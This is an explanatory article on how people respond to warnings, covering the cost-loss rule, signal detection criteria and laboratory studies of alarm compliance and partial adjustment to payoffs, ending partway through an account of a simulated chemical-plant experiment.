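# Response cost and payoffs in experiments on heeding warnings

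## What a warning costs to heed and to ignore

Heeding a warning usually means giving something up. Leaving a building when the fire alarm sounds takes time, and boarding up a shop before a storm takes money and a day's trade. This sacrifice is the response cost, which people bear whether or not the danger turns out to be real. People who ignore a warning lose something only if the danger is real. Psychologists, engineers, meteorologists and economists have run experiments that vary the response cost and the loss from ignoring a real danger, and compare participants' choices with those that would have produced the best outcome. Participants usually adjust in the right direction when either changes, but they adjust too little, so they heed too few warnings in some conditions and too many in others. This matters most where the response cost is high, as with warnings about artificial intelligence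 that call for regulation or a pause in development.

Judging whether people respond to warnings too rarely or too often requires a standard. The standard in these experiments comes from two short pieces of mathematics, one from weather forecasting and one from the psychology of perception, that give the same rule.

### Four outcomes and their values

In a kitchen with a smoke alarm, on a given evening, there is either a fire or no fire, and the cook either acts (turns off the stove, looks round, perhaps gets everybody out) or carries on cooking. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, has a name for each of the four combinations.

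| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cook acts | Hit | False alarm |
| Cook carries on | Miss | Correct rejection |

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" apply to the device as well as to the cook. An alarm that sounds when there is no fire is a false alarm whatever she does next, though it costs her something only if she acts on it. A fire is a miss if the alarm doesn't sound or if she ignores it.

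The values of the four outcomes, in money or any other unit, form the payoff matrix. In the kitchen, acting on a false alarm takes a few minutes and may ruin dinner, while a miss can destroy the house. Even so, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that somebody making a stir-fry might choose a higher threshold for the alarm. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fires, and no setting removes both errors as long as frying and the start of a fire can give the same reading.

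What the cook needs to know when the alarm sounds is its positive predictive value: the share of warnings that are true, which is the probability of danger given a warning. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the alarm sounds on 95 percent of evenings with a fire and on 2 percent of evenings without one, and that fire breaks out one evening in a thousand. Over 100,000 evenings there are 100 fires, and 95 of them set off the alarm. There are also 99,900 safe evenings, and 1,998 of those set it off too. So 95 alarms out of 2,093 are true, or about 4.5 percent. In general, by Bayes's theorem,

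$$\text{PPV} = \frac{P_{hit}\,p}{P_{hit}\,p + P_{FA}\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is how often the danger occurs, $P_{hit}$ is the chance of an alarm when there is danger and $P_{FA}$ the chance of an alarm when there is none. A rather good detector of a rare event therefore gives mostly false alarms. The phrase "false alarm rate" hides this, because some authors use it for the 2 percent of safe evenings on which the alarm sounds and others for the 95 percent of alarms that are false. Botzer and colleagues note that a manufacturer can state the first figure without knowing how common fires are, but the decision to respond depends on the second.

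### The cost-loss rule

Should the cook bother with an alarm that is wrong 95 times in 100? Weather forecasters have a simple way to answer such questions, the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century according to *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the danger comes. Going without protection costs $L$ if the danger comes and nothing if it doesn't, so at probability $p$ it costs $pL$ on average. Protection is the cheaper course when $C$ is less than $pL$, that is, when

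$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction on the right is the cost-loss ratio. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, takes protective action whenever the probability of the loss exceeds this ratio.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith applied the rule to Aesop's fable at contemporary prices. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars, so $C$ is 60 dollars. Three sheep are worth 200 dollars each, so $L$ is 600 dollars and the ratio $C/L$ is 0.1. The boy ought to cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10 percent, and the villagers ought to come even if up to nine in ten cries are false. At these prices, the villagers in the story were wrong to stop coming when about two in three cries had been false.

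The same result follows from a full payoff matrix. When a warning is all that a person has to go on, Botzer and colleagues show, responding is right if

$$\text{PPV}\cdot V_{hit} + (1-\text{PPV})\,V_{FA} > \text{PPV}\cdot V_{miss} + (1-\text{PPV})\,V_{CR}$$

where each $V$ is the value of one outcome. In the cost-loss model a hit and a false alarm are both worth $-C$, a miss $-L$ and a correct rejection 0. The left side becomes $-C$ and the right side $-\text{PPV}\cdot L$, so the person should respond when the positive predictive value exceeds $C/L$. If the cook's few minutes are worth 2 dollars and a fire would do 50,000 dollars of damage, the ratio is 0.00004. An alarm that is right 4.5 percent of the time clears that easily, and she should go and look every time.

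The rule applies as stated only when protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, $L$ has to be that part. The rule also leaves out any dislike of risk, so a village that would starve without its flock might sensibly run uphill at a probability below 10 percent. If $C$ is larger than $L$, no probability is high enough to justify heeding the warning.

Without a warning or forecast, a person can still apply the rule to how often the danger occurs. If the loss is 100 and the danger occurs half the time, protection that costs 25 is always worth buying, because 0.5 exceeds 25/100, and protection that costs 75 never is. The default action is the one that pays best without a warning. A warning is valuable to a risk-neutral person only if it can lead them to choose something other than that default.

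### Evidence that comes in degrees

An alarm is either on or off, but the cook can also smell the air, which gives graded evidence of danger. Many experiments give participants graded evidence, such as a faint tone in noise, and leave them to work out how probable the danger is. The standard model treats the strength of the evidence as a number drawn from one bell curve on safe occasions and from another, with a higher mean, on dangerous ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity $d'$. At $d' = 1$ the curves overlap heavily and mistakes are common.

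The person chooses a criterion, a strength of evidence above which they respond as if the danger were real. One way to express it is by its position $c$, counted from the point midway between the two means. The other is by a likelihood ratio, $\beta$: how many times more probable evidence of exactly that strength is when there is danger than when there is none. At the midpoint $\beta$ is 1, and a higher $\beta$ means that the person holds out for stronger evidence. The criterion that earns the most on average is

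$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{V_{CR}-V_{FA}}{V_{hit}-V_{miss}}$$

The top of the second fraction is what a needless response costs compared with doing nothing, and the bottom is what a needed response saves. The cost-loss values turn the top into $0-(-C) = C$ and the bottom into $-C-(-L) = L-C$, so that

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C}{L-C}$$

The best criterion is equivalent to the cost-loss rule. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of danger given the evidence are the prior odds $p/(1-p)$ times the likelihood ratio. When the evidence is exactly at the best criterion, the $p$ terms cancel and the odds are $C/(L-C)$, which correspond to a probability of $C/L$. Someone using the best criterion therefore responds whenever the evidence raises the probability of danger above the cost-loss ratio.

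$\beta$ is a likelihood ratio, but it is easy to misread as a probability, and experts have done so. Dusoir (1978), in *Kubovy on "A possible basis for conservatism in signal detection and probabilistic categorization tasks"*, identified a published argument that took a best criterion of 3 to mean a 75 percent chance of a signal. The criterion was 3 because signals came on a quarter of trials and the payoffs were symmetric. Evidence at that strength only raised the odds of a signal from 1 to 3 to even, so the correct figure was 50 percent.

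Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, place the best criterion at $c = \ln\beta^*/d'$. Because sensitivity ($d'$) is in the denominator, people with sharper evidence should let the payoffs sway them less.

When a person also has graded evidence, a warning shifts the criterion for acting on it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which the person and the alarm each have a sensitivity of 1 and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The best criterion is $-0.693$ without the alarm. It drops to about $-1.321$ when the alarm sounds, so weaker evidence is enough, and rises to 0.313 when the alarm stays silent.

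### Going half the distance

If the loss stays at 100, danger is present on half of all trials and sensitivity is 1, the formula gives a best $\beta$ of 25/75, or one third, when protection costs 25, and 75/25, or 3, when it costs 75. Experimenters have used these two costs in a cost-loss game with volunteers. The best criterion positions are $-1.10$ and $+1.10$, respectively. We can compare three people: one who finds the best criterion, one who moves only half as far from the midpoint, and one who stays at the midpoint whatever protection costs.

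| Cost of protection | Criterion | Responds when there is danger | Responds when there is none | Responds on all trials | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Best (−1.10) | 95% | 73% | 84% | 23.6 |
| 25 | Half the shift (−0.55) | 85% | 52% | 69% | 24.5 |
| 25 | No shift (0) | 69% | 31% | 50% | 27.9 |
| 75 | Best (+1.10) | 27% | 5% | 16% | 48.6 |
| 75 | Half the shift (+0.55) | 48% | 15% | 31% | 49.5 |
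| 75 | No shift (0) | 69% | 31% | 50% | 52.9 |

A person who adjusts only half as far as the best policy requires responds on 69 percent of trials when protection is cheap and on 31 percent when it is expensive, while the best policy responds on 84 and 16 percent. The same habit therefore produces too few responses when protection is cheap and too many when it is expensive. An observer who saw only one condition would conclude that this person ignores danger if protection was cheap, or is jumpy if it was expensive.

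The money at stake is modest. Someone who shifts their criterion only half as far as they should pays 0.9 more per trial than someone who uses the best criterion. But someone who ignored the evidence and always took the default action would pay 25 in the cheap condition and 50 in the expensive one, so the evidence can save at most about 1.4 per trial, and the person who makes half the shift gets roughly a third of that saving. Someone who doesn't shift at all does worse than someone who ignores the evidence.

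That person is nevertheless the most accurate of the three. With the criterion at the midpoint, 69 percent of responses are correct, compared with 61 percent for the policy that earns the most. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, found the same conflict in a simulation where a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost only 1. The most accurate criterion was right 84 percent of the time and earned 7.1 points a trial, while the criterion that earned the most was right 82 percent of the time and earned 7.5. A policy that produces many false alarms may therefore be a good one, and counting errors isn't enough to tell whether it is.

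Half the distance may overestimate how far people move their criterion in response to payoffs. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people recruited online judged which of two squares held more dots. On some trials a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other, so the best likelihood ratio was 3, as it is when protection costs 75. The median criterion was 0.19 to 0.30 from the midpoint, depending on the condition, while the best position was 0.67 to 0.74 away. Participants got no feedback after each answer and lost no points for wrong ones, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to real warnings. Experiments commonly find that people shift too little, and researchers have proposed several causes, including misjudged probabilities and mistaken beliefs about how the evidence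 varies.

Whether a criterion is too close to the middle depends on the participant's sensitivity. When protection is cheap, a criterion of $-0.55$ is half the best shift at $d' = 1$ but exactly the best shift at $d' = 2$. To claim that participants adjusted only partially, an experimenter therefore has to measure how well they can tell danger from safety as well as how often they respond.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

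Researchers usually call partial adjustment "conservatism" or "sluggish beta". "Conservatism" is ambiguous here because it has two other meanings that apply equally well to warnings.

Locke and Robinson define conservatism as placing the criterion between the midpoint and the best position. Dusoir's formal definition is consistent with this, since a conservative person's $\beta$ is below the best value when the best value is above 1, and above it when the best value is below 1. A conservative person has therefore not moved the criterion far enough from the midpoint, and may respond either too much or too little.

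Lynn and Barrett call a criterion "conservative" when it is high, so that the observer doesn't respond to weak evidence, and "liberal" when it is low. A conservative criterion suits situations where false alarms are costly, and a liberal one suits those where misses are costly.

Locke and Robinson describe a doctor who weighs the risk of a patient's death against the stress of a wrong cancer diagnosis, and who might lean towards a positive diagnosis when the case is ambiguous. Most people would call that cautious, or conservative in the ordinary sense, but in Lynn and Barrett's terms the doctor is liberal.

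The meanings of "conservative" can conflict, as the person who goes half the distance shows. When protection costs 25, this person is conservative because they moved too little, liberal because their $\beta$ is below 1, and less cautious than the costs warrant. When protection costs 75, they are conservative in both senses, because they moved too little and their $\beta$ is above 1, yet they protect more often than the payoffs justify. The terms "partial adjustment", "under-response" and "over-response" avoid this confusion.

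### Compliance and under-response

Compliance is taking the recommended action when a warning is given. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes it from reliance, which is what people do while the warning system is silent. Compliance is measured by counting how often people take the action. Judging whether they under-respond requires comparing that count with the policy that would have had the highest payoff, which changes with the cost of responding.

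Falling compliance as protection gets more expensive is therefore not evidence of a mistake. In the worked example, the best compliance rate falls from 84 percent to 16 percent. Someone whose rate falls from 69 to 31 has cut back too little, though a safety officer who saw only those two figures would probably complain that they had cut back too much. The best policy changes even more when an alarm is the only evidence. If half of all alarms are true and the loss is 100, a risk-neutral person should answer every alarm at a cost of 25 and none at a cost of 75. Someone who answers half of them at both costs answers too few at 25 and too many at 75, but their steady compliance rate hides both errors.

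Different people also face different costs from the same warning. Suppose warnings are true 60 percent of the time and recipients' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone follows the rule, 60 percent comply, and the 40 percent who don't are not making a mistake.

Low compliance can still matter a great deal to whoever issues the warnings. Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate $q$ to the cost-loss model, so that a warning leads to an average cost of $qC + (1-q)pL$. If $q$ stays the same however readily the forecaster warns, the best probability threshold for warning is still $C/L$. They then assume that people comply less as false alarms become more common, and model this very simply by setting $q$ equal to the warning threshold. When protection costs very little relative to the loss, and all forecast probabilities are equally common, this assumption raises the best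 threshold from near zero to about 58 percent. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings. Roulston and Smith offer imperfect compliance as a possible justification for such a high threshold, though they call the real relation between warning policy and compliance "poorly understood".

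## Detection tasks in which rewards and penalties change

The oldest evidence for partial adjustment comes from laboratory studies of hearing and sight. In their 1966 textbook on signal detection theory, David Green and John Swets described observers whose criteria were less extreme than the optimal ones. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) quotes their guess that people dislike giving the same answer on every trial and that a laboratory makes the dislike stronger. Participants who know that the experimenter is studying their hearing may think it irresponsible to give answers that don't depend on what they hear.

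Busemeyer and Myung (1992), in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*, called the pattern a robust finding, citing Green and Swets's book and Healy and Kubovy's *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules* (1981). Healy and Kubovy used a task that did not test the senses. Participants saw a number on a screen and decided whether it was the height of a man or a woman.

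An earlier experiment with the same task shows roughly how far people fall short. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, Healy and Kubovy (1977) drew women's heights from a bell curve with a mean of 163 centimetres and men's from one with a mean of 179.7, both with a standard deviation of 10. Twelve Yale students judged eight lists of 40 heights and learned the right answer after each height. Men's heights made up half of some lists and a quarter of others. Before each list, the students had to type in the correct number of men and women, so they all knew the base rate.

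When the stakes are equal for both errors, the best $\beta$ for answering "man" is 1 if men are half of the list and 3 if they are a quarter. The students averaged 1.26 and 1.65. In centimetres, the best cutoff rises from about 171.4 to 177.9, while the students' cutoff rose from roughly 172.7 to 174.3. Their shift of about 1.6 centimetres was a quarter of the best shift, 6.6 centimetres.

Another twelve students did a memory task with similar numbers, deciding whether each one had appeared on a list they had just studied. Their $\beta$ was 1.36 when half of the numbers were old and 1.35 when a quarter were, so they didn't adjust. The groups were small, and the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant in this experiment. The shortfall in the heights task is better supported, because many later experiments have reproduced it. Zheng and colleagues found it with both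 rewards and expectations about which answer was more likely.

Healy and Kubovy varied how often men came up but not the penalty for a mistake. The formula for the best criterion multiplies these two factors, so both affect it in the same way, but people respond to them differently.

### Setting the threshold of a fault alarm

In most detection experiments, the researcher has to infer the criterion from the participant's hits and false alarms. Botzer and colleagues avoided this by having 72 industrial engineering students set the threshold of a machine on a simulated production line. A sensor measured the density of the raw material for each product, and a cue turned red for a suspected fault or green for an intact product. The student then made or discarded the product using only the cue. Because the students chose the threshold directly and the machine's sensitivity was fixed, the experimenters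 could compare each setting with the best one without estimating how well the students themselves could perceive faults.

After a practice batch, the students worked through four batches of 40 products and could move the threshold after every ten products. In two batches they lost 120 points for a miss (making a faulty product) and 50 for a false alarm (discarding a good one). In the other two the penalties were reversed. Correct decisions earned nothing. Under each set of penalties, the chance of a fault was 15 percent in one batch and 85 percent in the other. The penalties and the chance of a fault stayed at the top of the screen. The students could earn up to about 7 dollars.

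Discarding a faulty product carried no penalty in this game, whereas heeding a warning usually costs something even when the danger is real. This does not change the best policy, which depends only on the differences between outcomes. With penalties of 50 for a false alarm and 120 for a miss, the best decisions are the same as when protection always costs 50 and prevents a loss of 170. The cost-loss ratio is then 50/170, or 0.29. With the penalties swapped, it is 120/170, or 0.71.

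A third of the students received no further information. Another third saw, for each threshold they considered, the alarm's hit rate and false alarm rate. The remaining third saw its predictive values, which are the probability that the product was faulty given a red cue and the probability that it was intact given a green one. Botzer and colleagues expected predictive values to help most.

The table gives the average settings of the two groups that had extra information. The scale is the natural logarithm of $\beta$, so 0 is the midpoint and a higher number means the alarm needs stronger evidence to turn red.

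| Chance of a fault | Costlier error | Best setting | Group shown hit and false alarm rates | Group shown predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.72 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −0.77 | −1.88 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −0.04 | −1.73 |

Swapping the penalties should have moved the threshold by about 1.7. Across all the students it moved by 0.46, again about a quarter of the way, from 0.00 when misses carried the larger penalty to 0.46 when false alarms did. The students responded better to the chance of a fault. Their average threshold was 1.19 when faults were rare and −0.72 when faults were common, a shift of 1.9 where 3.5 was best. The group shown predictive values made almost the full shift, but moved the threshold by only 0.2 when the penalties changed.

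The two groups in the table therefore erred under different conditions. Students who saw predictive values set the alarm to go off too rarely when misses carried the larger penalty and too often when false alarms did. The alarm's hit and false alarm rates suggest a sensitivity of about 2.5. At that sensitivity, the group's average setting would catch 71 percent of faults when faults were rare and misses carried the larger penalty, compared with 82 percent at the best setting. When faults were common and false alarms carried the larger penalty, it would reject 29 percent of good products, compared with 18 percent at the best setting.

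Students who saw hit and false alarm rates chose settings near the middle of the scale. These settings would reject too many products when faults were rare and too few when faults were common, whichever error carried the larger penalty. For example, when faults were rare and false alarms were heavily penalized, the average setting would reject 5 percent of good products, while the best setting would reject about 1 percent.

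Performance looks worse in points than in the averages. Someone who chose the best thresholds and always obeyed the alarm would lose about 5 points per product. The group shown predictive values lost 8.7, the group shown hit and false alarm rates lost 9.9, and the group with no extra information lost 11.8. Only the difference between the first and last of these groups was statistically reliable. A student who ignored the alarm and always took the default action, making every product when faults were rare and discarding every product when they were common, would have lost 12.75. The alarm therefore saved people who knew nothing about its error rates about one point per product, out of a possible saving of nearly eight.

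Average settings don't explain all of that loss. Students varied a lot in where they set the alarm's threshold. With no other evidence about the product, they should also have followed the alarm's cue every time, but they did so on only 90 to 95 percent of trials. They followed red cues more when faults were common and green cues more when faults were rare. This lost them points, though it is intuitive because a red cue is more likely to be right when faults are common.

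### Changing the odds or changing the price

The students may have found payoffs hard to use, or the penalties in the first experiment may only have required a smaller shift than the probabilities did. The second experiment separated these possibilities. Botzer and colleagues gave 57 students a starting batch in which 30 percent of products were faulty and the penalty for a false alarm was 2.4 times the penalty for a miss. In separate batches, they then changed either the chance of a fault, to 85 percent, or the penalties, to 9 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss. They had chosen the numbers so that either change moved the best setting from 1.72 to −0.86.

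| | Starting batch | After the change in penalties | After the change in fault probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 1.72 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Group shown hit and false alarm rates | 0.51 | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Group shown predictive values | 1.30 | 0.39 | −1.61 |

When the penalties changed, both groups moved the threshold by about 0.9, or 35 percent of the best shift of 2.6. When the probability changed, the group shown hit and false alarm rates moved it about as far as they had for the penalties, while the group shown predictive values moved it by 2.9, which was too far. Telling people how often an alarm would be right made them much more responsive to the frequency of the danger but no more responsive to the penalties.

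Botzer and colleagues also asked the students how they had chosen their thresholds. Many said they aimed for about 95 percent on one of the two figures they could see and about 85 percent on the other. This rule works passably when the figures are hit and correct-rejection rates, but it never produces an extreme threshold. When the figures are predictive values, it produces thresholds that follow the base rate closely and depend little on the penalties. The students seem to have been unwilling to accept an alarm that was often wrong, even when heavy penalties for misses made such an alarm the best choice.

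If faults are rare, occurring less than once in a thousand products, a person who insists on a positive predictive value above 80 percent will set the threshold so high that the alarm detects hardly any faults. Botzer and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. Their participants had all taken statistics courses, where 95 percent is a familiar number, so other people might use a different rule. The researchers advise calculating thresholds and setting them automatically where possible.

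In an earlier study, published in 1998, Mark Lehto, Jason Papastavrou and Walter Giffen compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people whose threshold a computer kept at the best setting. According to Botzer and colleagues, the two groups performed almost equally well. However, the people who set their own thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time.

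Average shifts don't distinguish people who move their threshold too little from people who move it the wrong way. If people make the full adjustment 70 percent of the time and an equally large one in the wrong direction the other 30 percent, the average shift is 40 percent of the best one, just as if everyone had moved too little. Some of the partial adjustment in group averages may therefore be a mixture of good adjustments and reversed ones. The two errors need different remedies, because a person who moves too little needs to be bolder, while one who moves the wrong way has misunderstood what the threshold does.

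### Responding to worthless warnings

People can also adjust only partially to the quality of a warning. A warning is worthless if it is equally likely to sound whether or not there is danger. Its positive predictive value then equals the base rate of danger, so people who have evidence of their own should judge that evidence by the same criterion whether or not the alarm sounds.

In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students judged a visual display in a simulated production task and also saw a warning indicator, which was informative for some of them and worthless for others. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but those with worthless warnings kept responding to them throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display being judged.

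Responding more readily only when a useless indicator lights up is over-response that no payoff matrix can justify. If false alarms carry only a small penalty, people should respond more readily on every trial. A person who lowers their criterion for responding when the indicator lights up may also raise it when the indicator stays off, and so miss dangers they would otherwise have caught.

People make the opposite error with useful warnings, relying on them too little. The better a warning is, the further the criterion a person uses when the alarm sounds should be from the one they use when it is silent. Botzer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did separate the two criteria, but by less than the warning's quality justified. People who give every warning roughly average weight will rely too much on bad warnings and too little on good ones.

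### The security patrol

In the experiments so far, participants lost at most about five and a half times as much from one error as from the other. People might do better when one error is plainly intolerable and the other hardly matters, and Kantner and colleagues built a task to test this. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara studied 70 computer-generated figures of "suspicious" people, then went on a simulated patrol and judged whether each person they met was suspicious or innocent.

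On one kind of patrol, anyone the students called suspicious would only be searched and questioned. The instructions said that it was very important not to miss a suspicious person and that stopping innocent people was fine. On the other kind, a suspect would face "aggressive pursuit, probable injury, and capture". The students then had to avoid accusing innocent people, and it was fine if some suspicious people escaped.

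The experimenters made the figures so alike that memory was almost no help. In the first experiment, 112 students called 51 percent of the studied figures old or suspicious, and 46 percent of the new ones. With such poor evidence, the students could avoid misses on the first patrol only by stopping everybody, and false alarms on the second only by accusing nobody. They leaned in the right direction on both patrols, but not nearly far enough. They missed 31 percent of suspicious people when misses were the error to avoid, and accused 39 percent of innocent people when false alarms were.

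Half of the students got feedback after every answer, including a reprimand after each serious error. False accusations fell to about 25 percent, but misses rose by about ten points, to about 41 percent. Kantner and colleagues think the feedback taught the students that "innocent" was usually the correct answer, since only 30 percent of the figures were suspicious, even though favoring that answer made them worse at what the patrol required. When they made suspicious and innocent figures equally common in a second experiment, feedback no longer increased misses.

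Nobody was really hurt by errors in the first experiment, and its instructions set no penalty for either error. The second experiment, with 234 students, therefore included a version without the patrol story in which students could win or lose money. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 20 cents for each costly error, and lost nothing for the other error. The table gives the rates of the costly error in both experiments, with a range where two groups of students did the same task.

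| Task | Feedback | False alarms when these were the costly error | Misses when these were the costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, 30% suspicious | No | 39% | 31% |
| Patrol, 30% suspicious | Yes | about 25% | about 41% |
| Patrol, 50% suspicious | No | 34–41% | 31–32% |
| Patrol, 50% suspicious | Yes | 35% | 22–25% |
| Money, 50% old figures | No | 32–33% | 28–29% |
| Money, 50% old figures | Yes | 19–24% | 19–20% |

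Without feedback, money worked no better than the story. With feedback, money reduced false alarms more than the story did, but students still made the costly error about one time in five.

With these payments, the best $\beta$ is one third when misses are costly and 3 when false alarms are, equivalent to cost-loss ratios of 0.25 and 0.75. Although neither value looks extreme, low sensitivity pushes the best criterion away from the midpoint, and sensitivity here was only about 0.15. The best criterion was therefore more than seven standard deviations from the midpoint, beyond any figure that would appear on the screen, so in practice the best policy was to give the same answer every time.

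A student who did that would earn 5 cents a trial on average. One who guessed and made the costly error 30 percent of the time would earn 2 cents. The participants' memories were only slightly better than guessing, so those without feedback gave up about half of the available money. Kantner and colleagues infer that boredom wasn't the main reason, since few people would pay to vary their answers. This seems plausible but not conclusive. Over a test of 140 figures, 3 cents a trial comes to about 4 dollars, and some undergraduates might well give that up to relieve the monotony.

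In the third experiment, 91 students went on two patrols each, one of them without any evidence to judge by. Before that patrol, they learned that their equipment had broken down, so they couldn't study any suspicious people in advance. They were told that clothing, skin colour, posture and expression revealed nothing, and that the only reliable guide was the kind of patrol they were on. Even then, the lowest rates of serious error were 24 percent for false alarms and 32 percent for misses. Some students admitted afterwards that they had judged by appearance anyway, because they had "nothing else to go on". Healy and Kubovy found something similar in 1978 when they replaced the items in a memory test's study list with rows of dashes. Participants had nothing to remember but knew the base rate, and they still adjusted too little.

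Kantner and colleagues conclude that people would rather try to be right than apply a rule that avoids the worst error, which is close to Green and Swets's original guess. Experience of the ordinary patrol seemed to help students stop trying to be right. Those who had already struggled through it shifted their criterion about three times as far on the patrol without study as they had on the ordinary one. Students who began with the patrol without study shifted no further on it than on the ordinary patrol.

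Some people did do what the task required, although the averages don't show it. On the patrol without study, 16 of the 91 students reduced at least one of the two serious errors to the minimum, compared with two on the ordinary patrol. In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020) found that such differences between people last. They tested people repeatedly, in some experiments on ten days over six weeks, and encouraged them to shift their criteria with instructions, payments or changes in the base rate. People tended to shift by a similar amount each time, and neither personality nor motivation explained why some shifted more than others. Those who shifted too little could still set very strict criteria for saying that they were highly confident, so Layher and colleagues suspect that they were able to shift further but unwilling to.

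## Answering alarms while busy with another task

The students on Botzer and colleagues' production line had nothing to do except respond to the cue. Most people who hear an alarm at work are already busy, and heeding it takes attention from what they were doing. This response cost is hard to measure because it depends on what the person would have achieved in those few seconds. Experimenters can measure it by giving participants a second task that earns points. Results from three laboratory studies differ on how well busy people choose whether to answer an alarm.

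### Matching without a payoff matrix

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, presented alarms to 138 undergraduates who were working on a demanding coordination task. A quarter, half or three quarters of the alarms were true. The alarms also differed in urgency, with green, yellow or red lights and matching sounds from aircraft cockpits. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

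Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms looks like a mistake, because if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one and the stakes never change, the best response to one alarm is the best response to all of them. If 75 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who answers a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time.

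It isn't clear that the students faced such a problem. The paper's abstract mentions no payments or penalties, and neither does the abstract of *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same percentages. Without payoffs there is no cost-loss ratio, so nobody can calculate whether the students should have answered all or none of the alarms when 25 percent were true.

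A busy person may also have good reason to answer some alarms and ignore others. Interrupting the task does little harm during a lull and a lot at a critical moment. Suppose that this harm varies evenly between zero and the loss from ignoring a real danger. Someone who followed the cost-loss rule perfectly would then answer 25 percent of alarms when 25 percent are true and 75 percent when 75 percent are true, just as a probability matcher would.

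The students' costs probably didn't vary so neatly. But Bliss found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm "modestly but significantly" changed how often students responded, so at least some of their choices depended on more than the share of true alarms. The study is good evidence for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond, but it can't show whether the students responded too rarely.

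### Fast and slow responses

The strongest evidence against partial adjustment comes from Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. John Swets had helped to describe partial adjustment in the 1966 textbook on signal detection. In the 1995 experiment, participants did a tracking task while warnings of varying predictive value appeared. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings. Participants were therefore worse off if they left the tracking task or responded late to a warning, and the researchers could compare their behaviour with the best strategy.

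Getty and colleagues measured how long participants took to respond to warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. In between, response times formed two clusters, one quick and one slow. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014) that quick responses dominated when at least 39 percent of warnings were true, and slow responses dominated at 25 percent, the lowest value in the experiment. Getty and colleagues judged participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the payoffs.

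If so, participants weighed the danger against their other work about as well as they could have. Even the two clusters in the middle range make sense, because near the break-even point participants earn almost the same whether they respond quickly or slowly.

The result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Getty and colleagues varied the predictive value of the warnings but kept the payoffs the same. Botzer and colleagues' students also adjusted well to the frequency of faults when they could see predictive values, but they barely changed their behavior when the penalties changed. Getty and colleagues' participants responded almost optimally under one set of payoffs, and might have responded the same way under another. Getty and colleagues also called their experiment preliminary. It shows that people can balance attention against danger very well, but not that they would adjust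 if the payoffs changed.

### Equal penalties in a chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated control room. The participants kept a chemical plant supplied by calculating how much of each chemical to order, and each correct order earned 1.5 points. Meanwhile, containers of the finished product passed a control station that showed a green light or a red alarm. Participants could send each container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. The points determined a cash bonus that could more than double the basic payment of 7 euros.

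In all five groups, the alarm sounded for 80 percent of bad containers and 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied how often containers were bad, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants had 100 practice trials with feedback and then saw the alarm's exact error rates, so ignorance of those rates is a poor explanation for how they responded afterward.

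In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. The penalty for answering a false alarm was the same as for ignoring a true one, so the best policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were true and none if fewer than half were. The table shows what the students did in the second of two blocks. Students who answered at least 90 percent of alarms are counted as answering nearly all, and those who ignored at least 90 percent as answering almost none.

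| Share of alarms that were true | Best policy | Answered almost none | Answered some | Answered nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | None | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | Makes no difference | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | All | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Excluding the group for whom the choice of policy made no difference, 28 of 44 students followed the best policy or came close. That is a far larger share than the 10 percent whom Bliss and colleagues found responding to all alarms or none. The payoffs, the practice and the exact error rates may have helped. Average response rates rose with the share of true alarms and, up to 50 percent, almost equalled it, but most individual students weren't matching their response rates to that share.

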